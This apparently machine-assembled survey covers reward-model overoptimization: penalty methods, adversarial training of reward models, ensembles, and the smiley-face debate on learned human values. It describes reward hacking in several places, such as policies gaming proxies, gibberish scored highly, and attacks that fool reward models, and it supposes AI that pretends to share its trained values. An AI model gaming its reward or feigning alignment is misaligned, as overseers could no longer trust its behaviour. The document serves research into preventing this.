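Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization by changing one line. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses are well covered by the comparison data, which the standard method can't guarantee. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy.

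### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

The ordinary KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions over time.

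Their theorem gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² is the divergence. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2, so a proxy gain of 1.6 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain below 1.2 guarantees no improvement.

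The team tested several penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each penalty's figure is the median of five runs at the best strength tried.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Ordinary KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
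|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the disasters in every setting, but in the pandemic and insulin simulations the policy performed about as well as it had at the start. The new penalty allowed real improvement in both.

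For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing situations is the same as penalizing responses, so the only comparison in the last row is between chi-squared and KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27, so it is weak evidence for chi-squared. The KL penalty alone accounts for most of the recovery from 9.16. True reward here was the score of a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit that model too. They expect the situations a policy reaches to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. They also selected the best penalty strength by true reward, which developers can't do.

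### Where researchers keep the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard with learned reward models. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use one, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says it is often added and preserves fluency and diversity.

Practice varies more in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) says a KL penalty is common there too, to prevent drift. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes one mainly to keep training stable when data are limited. It also allows the reference policy to be a moving average of the trained one, which weakens the tie to the original model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement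 in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) state the objective without a KL term. *Soft-SVeRL* describes exact checks as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy".

Such rewards do rule out the heavy-tailed failure, because a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one never gives more than 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training, so a one-in-a-billion answer that fools the checker would still appear less than once in 45,000 attempts. Without a penalty, nothing limits that increase, and a bounded reward isn't enough to prevent failure. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested also gave scores between 0 and 1, yet training against one of them ended with the policy producing a single empty sentence. The case for dropping the penalty therefore depends on how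 rarely the checker accepts a wrong answer.

None of these papers shows whether the developers of leading commercial models use a KL penalty. Training may have included a KL term even if the written objective omits it, since authors often leave such terms out of a general description.

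## Can the reward model be changed so that its peak is sound?

Researchers have had partial success. An image classifier trained to resist small changes to its input has peaks that people can recognize, even when the search uses no prior. Similar training makes reward models harder to exploit, but new attacks on the retrained models usually still find answers that score too high.

### Training a classifier against small changes

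Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss on its training photographs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each photograph that a small change can produce:

minimize the average over photographs x of [the largest loss at x + δ, for any change δ of length at most ε]

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. In each round, the algorithm first takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, keeping the length of the total change within ε. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven pixel steps and an ε of 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a change of that length moves each value by about 2/255,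 which is hardly visible.

The weighted-sum classifier from the earlier example would do badly in this training. It had 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of the right object scored about 7.5. A change of length 3 can lower that score by 11.6, which is more than the object contributed. Now suppose another classifier uses only 1,000 of the values, with weights of 0.06 or −0.06, and a photograph of the object matches the signs of 75 percent of them. The photograph still scores 7.5, but a change of length 3 can lower the score by at most 5.7. The peak is also much lower, since setting all 1,000 values to their extremes gives a score of 30. That is four times the photograph's score, while the first classifier's peak was 100 times its photograph's score.

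### Recognizable peaks without a prior

Engstrom and colleagues maximized the activation of single neurons in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, starting from random noise or photographs and using no penalty, blurring or random shifts. The results from an ordinary network looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. An adversarially trained network produced recognizable features. Each of its neurons gave the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. The search went far beyond the small image changes used in adversarial training, so the training had improved the neurons' responses well away from the photographs too.

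The team describes adversarial training as a prior built into the network. When the search uses no prior, the features in the image come from the network itself. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that their visualization trap was harder to set in an adversarially trained network.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) maximized class scores in the same way and got realistic pictures of the chosen categories. It helped that each run started from a blurry random image with the typical colours and layout of its category and could move only a limited distance from it, though that limit was 13 times the ε used in training.

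Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Their method did better on the Inception Score (259 against 233, with 332 for real photographs), which uses another classifier to judge how recognizable and varied a set of images is. It did much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They suggest that their Inception Score may be inflated because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often carry over to other classifiers.

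### What robust training costs and misses

Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 57.9 percent in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. On photographs altered to mislead the network, accuracy rose from 0.1 to only 35.2 percent. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because each weight update requires seven extra gradient steps on the pixels.

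Milder adversarial training may reduce accuracy less. *MAGIC* (2022) trains a "quasi-robust" classifier with a small ε, which keeps high accuracy and can still be used to synthesize images. Robust classifiers also combine well with a prior. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model served as the prior and produced better images when guided by a robust classifier than by an ordinary one.

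Adversarial training does not correct a feature that is wrong but easy to see. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras. When they raised its "horse" score on pictures of zebras, the result was not a plausible horse, and the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Small pixel changes cannot remove a blue sky, so adversarial training gives the network no reason to ignore it. They propose richer training data, in which the sky alone would not separate the categories. A reward model that has learned to score long answers higher has the same kind of fault.

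### Adding false peaks to the training data

Text has no equivalent of a change too small to see, so researchers have to choose other kinds of bad input to train against. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces a method called Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find them:

1. Take the reward model to be repaired, with score r₁, and a second reward model, with score r₂. Rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
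2. Train a policy to maximize r₁ − λr₂, with λ around 10. An answer gets this reward only if its r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.
3. Keep the answers for which r₁ − λr₂ is unusually high, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
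5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat.

With λ at 10, an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −3 on the second gets a reward of 32, while one that scores 4 on both gets −36. Training therefore pushes the policy toward answers on which the models disagree, and these may be far from the first model's peak. No person labels the new pairs, because the method treats a low score from the second model as a sign that the answer is bad.

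In tests on three leading reward models, human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100 percent of sampled pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, and in 83 and 79 percent for two larger Nvidia models. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the first Nvidia model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the second Nvidia model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

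The team then applied the whole method to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. This result is less certain because AI models judged the quality of the answers. In the earlier test on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model, one of the same judges confirmed 71 percent of the attacks and another only 24 percent.

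In a separate experiment that used a larger reward model to measure true quality, the method improved the best policy only slightly. Its main benefit was that quality fell less with further training. The method tripled total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

### Using several reward models at once

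An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four reward models score an answer at 3 and a fifth scores it at −2. The mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. The last two methods give lower scores than the mean because they penalize disagreement between the models. But if all five models score a piece of gibberish at 40, all three methods return 40.

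Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the measure of true quality and mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers led to overoptimization when they used the ensemble's mean score, but not when they used the two cautious methods. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of strength 0.01 prevented it without noticeably worsening the policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy significantly worse.

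All five models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much sharing a pretrained model matters. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary comparisons, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. The team then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and had the others score its choices. Reward models built on a different pretrained model scored those choices significantly lower than those built on the same one.

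Many different scoring rules can fit the same human comparisons equally well, yet disagree about answers unlike those people compared. What a reward model learned in pretraining helps determine which rule it ends up with, so models with the same base tend to score unfamiliar answers in the same way. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models described earlier differed because they had different bases.

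Ensembles with different bases worked better. With the largest reward models on a summarization task, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles with one base and 85.3 percent for single models. But few developers can afford to pretrain several language models, and cheaper designs share one base. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network and reports that true quality was about the same as with three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA weights resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

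Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that ensembles with different bases did not prevent. For example, the share of a chatbot's answers containing lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the task rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, which left less to get wrong. Labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so every reward model could learn these preferences from the same data, whatever its base.

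Disagreement between models also poorly predicts the quality of ordinary answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that its correlation with true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for those the adversarial policy found. Penalizing disagreement may therefore add noise where the reward model works well, and it has no effect on errors that all the models share.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers low

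A conservative reward model is trained to give low scores to off-distribution answers. RRM, an earlier method, adds training comparisons that include answers to unrelated prompts. The Adv-RM paper describes RRM as a strong competitor but reports that training with Adv-RM was more stable.

Training a reward model on unrelated or random text has limited benefit. The models that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish already gave random tokens very low scores. Conservative training therefore has to lower the scores of the inputs that a search would reach.

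Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, come closer to this. During training, they alter each answer in a way that should not improve it, and add a penalty if the score rises:

w × max(0, score of altered answer − score of original)²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. If a change raises the score from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9w, and if the score falls, there is no penalty. The changes include misspellings and swapped words, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradient, and unrelated sentences inserted into the answer. Their combined method also alters the numbers by which the network represents each token, which can change by any small amount. This is the closest counterpart to adversarial training on images.

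Language models trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to the reference policy. An AI judge preferred their answers in about 46 percent of comparisons, preferred answers from models trained against ordinary reward models in 39 to 43 percent, and called the rest ties. The reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3 to 62.9 percent.

A reward model can be too conservative. If it gives low scores to everything unfamiliar, a policy trained on it would be less likely to find answers better than any in the training data, because those answers are also off-distribution.

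### Labelling the behaviour that scores highest

ReQueST, the algorithm from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, uses activation maximization with a prior to repair a reward model. It searches for a sequence of situations and actions, τ, that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p is the probability a generative model gives the sequence. One choice of J is the total predicted reward, which leads the search to whatever the reward model currently scores highest. Other choices lead it to behaviour with very low predicted reward, behaviour on which an ensemble disagrees, or behaviour unlike anything already labeled. The user labels each result as good, neutral or unsafe. The paper names feature visualization as one of its inspirations.

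In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area and avoid a trap. The first examples showed it moving up and to the right through neutral ground until it reached the goal. The reward model wrongly extended this pattern, so its highest predicted rewards lay beyond the goal, in the upper right corner. The search selected positions there, and the user labeled them neutral. After a few more labels, the highest-scoring positions were inside the goal. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents trained with two simpler methods entered it 75 percent of the time.

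The user in these tests was a program that knew the true reward. The search for high reward may also have contributed less than the example suggests. Leaving it out did not hurt performance in this task as long as the other searches continued, while leaving out the search for disagreement did hurt performance.

The best strength for the prior depended on the task. The navigation test used no prior, because the trap was in an area the agent rarely visited in training, and a search confined to familiar behaviour would have missed it. In the car-racing game, searches worked best when restricted to sequences that were possible under the generative model, since unrealistic images are hard for a user to label. A prior strong enough to keep the results understandable can therefore keep the search from finding the errors that need correcting.

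*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later applied ReQueST to a task in which an agent collects objects in a 3D world, with all the data provided by human contractors. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

### Attacking a repaired reward again

Adv-RM's own attack stopped working after two rounds of repair. This shows that the reward model had learned to reject the answers this attack produces. Other false peaks may remain, and the attack can't find any where both of its reward models wrongly score an answer highly.

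Tamber and colleagues attacked their repaired reward models with several methods, including one they had not trained against. Each attack could edit a rejected answer up to 512 times to make it outscore the preferred answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 edits.

| Training | Misspellings and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps |
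|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) |
| Against small changes to token representations | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) |

Combined training made every attack harder, but it barely reduced the success of plausible word swaps, which it had not trained against. In these swaps, a language model suggests replacements that fit the context. Some may have actually improved an answer, for instance by correcting a wrong fact, but probably too few to explain a 97 percent success rate. Of the methods in the table, the one most like adversarial training on images gave the least protection.

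In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) attack the reward again after every repair. Their reward is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that one language model writes and another applies, so it has no trained parameters to correct. One model writes a useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible, and also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, the system adds criteria that favour the honest answer.

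The useless answers led by an average of 0.43 before repair, and new ones led by only 0.01 after the repairs that the system kept. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the system keeps a repair only if the next attack has a smaller lead. After the first repair made during training, the useless answer still came too close or won in 247 of 293 cases.

A repair can make a reward better to train on even when the next attack exploits it in another way. On a benchmark of medical tasks written by physicians, a model trained with the attacks and repairs scored 0.533, compared with 0.506 for one trained without them.

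## Does the "most face-like image" say anything about AI systems that learn human values?

The image that a face detector scores highest is evidence about what happens when a system searches hard for inputs that maximize a learned score, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a network can learn what people value. In a dispute that began over smiles, people arguing about AI risk have often treated these two questions as one.

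### Happiness learned from smiles

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines that love people. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the learned recognizer into more intelligent machines as their basic values, giving it the role that a reward model has today.

*Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an early objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that quintillions of tiny mannequins would also satisfy the recognizer, and that the machine would appear to work until it could replace people with them. A 2006 draft changed the example from mannequins to microscopic smiley faces that filled the galaxy.

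Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, since it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn the difference. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the recognizer would determine what the machine valued, so the machine would not treat it as code to check and hand back if faulty, and more intelligence would not correct it. Training would not correct it either, because the machine could not make such smiley faces until it was too powerful for people's frowns to matter.

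In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explains why training examples alone don't determine which rule a network learns. Suppose the positive examples are smiles and the negative examples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. One rule that fits them counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another doesn't. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Which of the fitting rules a network learns depends on its own tendencies, which may differ from ours.

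Later experiments support part of each position. Retraining on fooling images made Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier much less confident in them, so networks can learn such distinctions from examples. But someone had to find the fooling images first, and retraining did not protect the digit classifier. The combination that Hibbard thought contradictory also occurs in a milder form, since some reward models scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers even though they were built from capable language models.

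Yudkowsky also objected that even a perfect smile recognizer would fail, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles. This would be a fault in the choice of what to measure. The image generators that learned to make blurred pictures when rewarded for small files had the same problem, although their score contained no learned errors. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard acknowledged an error in the original proposal, which by then had developed into a proposal for a machine that would learn to recognize people's "long-term life satisfaction".

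### Faces that keep their noses

Yudkowsky also argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the result. A machine that learned everything people value except their dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet the network behind the website This Person Does Not Exist almost never makes such mistakes. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors, and Grace doubted that small errors in values would be disastrous. The argument does not cover systems that only pretend to share the values they were trained on, whose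 real goals could be almost anything.

The one-word answers described earlier fit this view. Most of the reward models scored a form of "love" highest, which would be surprising if they had missed something vital about what people like. However, that search covered only a few hundred thousand answers.

### The typical face and the highest-scoring face

Realistic samples did not persuade Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, who wanted to see whether the *maximally* face-like image would look human. The argument that followed was largely about what this image would be.

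A commenter called cfoster0 proposed using the most probable output of a face generator. One such generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into a picture. Zero is the most probable value for each number, and setting them all to zero produces an ordinary face.

Another commenter, leogao, replied that this was the wrong maximum, because someone trying to write an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality. The most probable essay would be a single word, or one word repeated to the end. Yoshida and colleagues later found that a language model's most probable response is often empty, which supports this.

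The all-zero face is also less informative than it seems. A typical list of 512 random numbers is at a distance of about 22.6 (the square root of 512) from the all-zero list, so a list of zeros is very unusual even though no other list is more probable. The most probable list also need not produce the most probable picture. The test shows that the generator still works at an unusual input, but it did not involve searching for a high score.

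A generator has no face score to maximize, so a third participant suggested using the discriminator, the network that learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. This participant predicted a result at least as strange as DeepDream's pictures, but had not tried it. The discriminator would be an odd choice. For a given generator, the ideal discriminator's output is

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

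where the two terms are the probabilities of image x among real photographs and among generated ones. If the generator were perfect, the output would be 0.5 for every face, and no face would score higher than another. The discriminator measures the remaining differences between the two sets of images, and its training gives it little reason to score other images sensibly. A monstrous peak would therefore not show that a network had failed to learn what faces look like.

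Bardon and colleagues' experiment on monkeys' face neurons is closer to what Soares asked for. Their search found images that excited these neurons as much as faces did but that people did not see as faces. This supports Soares, though one neuron is only part of how a monkey recognizes faces. Adversarially trained classifiers, however, have recognizable peaks even without a prior. Strange peaks are common in learned detectors, but whether a detector has one depends on how it was trained.

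### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

Grace's argument depends on what a "small" error in learned values means. Suppose a learned score never differs from the true value of a plan by more than ε. Let A be the truly best plan and B the plan with the highest learned score. Then

true value of B ≥ learned score of B − ε ≥ learned score of A − ε ≥ true value of A − 2ε

so choosing B loses at most 2ε, however thorough the search. If errors in learned values are small in this sense, Grace is right.

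Tests on ordinary examples measure average error, which can be small even when the highest-scoring plan is worthless. Suppose a million plans have true values between 0 and 10, and a learned score is exact for all of them except one worthless plan, which it scores at 100. The average error is only 0.0001. Yet picking the highest-scoring plan selects the worthless one every time, even though a random pick would select it only once in a million times.

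Most real searches fall between these extremes. If a system draws 1,000 plans at random and takes the best-scoring one, it chooses the worthless plan about 0.1 percent of the time. With a million draws, it does so 63 percent of the time. Realistic samples from a face generator are evidence that its average error is low, but Soares was asking about its largest error.

Reward models have errors of the second kind. Zhang and colleagues produced gibberish that a leading reward model scored far higher than good answers. No one has measured such errors for anything as broad as human values, but it would be surprising if a model of a harder concept were more accurate about the inputs it scores highest.

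### Planners that prefer realistic plans

Jacob Cannell objected that Soares had described an outdated kind of system. DeepDream maximizes a score, but a diffusion model doesn't. It combines a model of what images are like with a network that steers it towards a request. Cannell expected future AI systems to plan in a similar way, choosing plans according to

p(plan | good outcome) ∝ p(plan) × p(good outcome | plan)

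where p(plan) comes from a model that has learned which sequences of events are realistic. Giving such a planner more computation makes it sample more accurately from this distribution. It doesn't push the planner towards the highest possible score.

This is correct about sampling, but the distribution being sampled can still be bad. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as this distribution, and in the earlier three-answer example it almost never produced gibberish at β = 4 and almost always did at β = 1. A perfect sampler would reproduce both results. Cannell agreed that weighting the score too heavily produces bizarre images, but considered this a badly chosen setting, not a flaw in the approach.

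Whether the score has a limit also matters. Cannell expected an advanced planner to use a single number for utility, and unlike a probability, that number has no limit unless someone imposes one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who had criticized Grace's argument, pointed out that a generator trained for long enough against a fixed discriminator eventually finds a defect in it. Cannell asked why anyone would keep the discriminator fixed instead of improving it along with the generator. But developers often train against a fixed reward model. Kang and colleagues, for example, trained image generators against a fixed aesthetic score, and the pictures turned into abstract textures.

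Repairing the score, as Adv-RM does, helps, but new attacks on repaired models usually still succeed. Hibbard suggested a similar approach in 2004, in which a happiness recognizer would keep learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could then make things that the recognizer would count as people agreeing.

Cannell also predicted that a planner of this kind with a weak score would fail by producing a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy child, rather than a monstrous face. The policy that only announced a solution and the one that played a silent teacher already show a mild version of this failure. A person could do either, so a prior that favours realistic behaviour gives only limited protection.

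### Does staying realistic cost quality?

In leogao's view, restraints of this kind work by giving up quality for typicality. That is acceptable for faces, which are common in the training images, but it is a serious limitation if the goal is a plan better than any people have made, because such a plan would also be unusual.

For modest improvements, the experiments are mostly evidence against this trade-off. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries improved under a strong KL penalty. In all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the policy with a chi-squared penalty achieved higher true reward than both the unrestrained policy and the reference policy. Up to a point, staying close to familiar behaviour improves quality because it keeps the search where the score is accurate.

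The limitation appears when the best answer is rare. The KL penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million answer is the same whether that answer is brilliant or nonsense, so only the reward model's score can distinguish them, and that score is least reliable for unusual answers.

Cannell replied that a planner could learn from its own simulated plans as well as from human behaviour, and so consider plans no person would think of. This would move the prior and so weaken its restraint, as with the image generators that had a moving reference. Cannell recognized that the plans would drift towards whatever the score favours, but thought developers could correct for it.

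To make the disagreement testable, leogao predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard or impossible to steer into producing good faces. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' generators, and it is mixed. The generator trained on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly objects, produced convincing scenes for a classifier of places. The captioning experiment went badly for people and giraffes, which were not among the generator's training categories, but the captioning network may have been the cause. leogao's test would require removing every image of the target from the training data, which neither experiment did.

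### A bad face is cheap and easy to spot

In a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's argument more persuasive, Erdil argued that a low average error rate is not enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic. By contrast, a generator that draws one hideous face in a million harms nobody, and its developers can correct it. Grace had once seen the website produce a face made of neon green goo, with no consequences.

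Fernandez would have trusted the network to draw a face even if the whole world depended on it. The two agreed that faces are a special case because people can judge a drawing of a face almost perfectly by looking at it, but can't judge most plans that way. If someone asks an AI system to keep a diamond safe, a thief may tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place after the theft. Training on human judgments would then reward whatever looks good on the screen.

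Text is harder for people to judge than faces but easier than plans. Anyone can see that gibberish is a bad answer, so people could correct a reward model that favours it. But labelers often disagree, and they can share a bias, such as the slight preference for longer summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all learned. Collecting more judgments won't remove a bias that the labelers share.

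### Whether training ever reaches the peak

All of this matters less if AI systems never get near the peak of their reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce systems that seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward by putting trash in a can, training strengthens its habits of noticing trash and picking it up. The robot may later work out that pressing a button would also earn reward, but training has never strengthened button-pressing, so the robot has no particular motive to press it.

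Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require the system to explore far more than a real one could. A machine that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that researchers should study what training builds inside the system instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximize. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world.

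Even those methods can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a network must repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the left lever is rewarded at first, a network with no memory learns to pull it and continues to do so after the reward moves to the right lever. A network that receives its own history of rewards can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further training. Both networks are trained by the same method, but the second has learned to track where the reward is.

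Other systems search for a high score by design, such as best-of-n sampling and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead for the moves with the highest estimated value. Turner's argument does not cover these systems. Grace gives a separate reason to expect fewer of them: customers may prefer systems that do a job predictably to ones that look for strange new ways to achieve a goal.

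A policy also doesn't need to want reward to exploit a reward model. The policy that wrote "easily easily easily" didn't need a concept of a classifier or a score, because training simply made high-scoring strings more probable. Turner's point about exploration still applies, since training can only strengthen what a policy already produces. A few of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answers even before reinforcement learning, so there was already something to strengthen. A false peak that a policy never comes near during training would do no harm until a stronger search or a new situation led to it.
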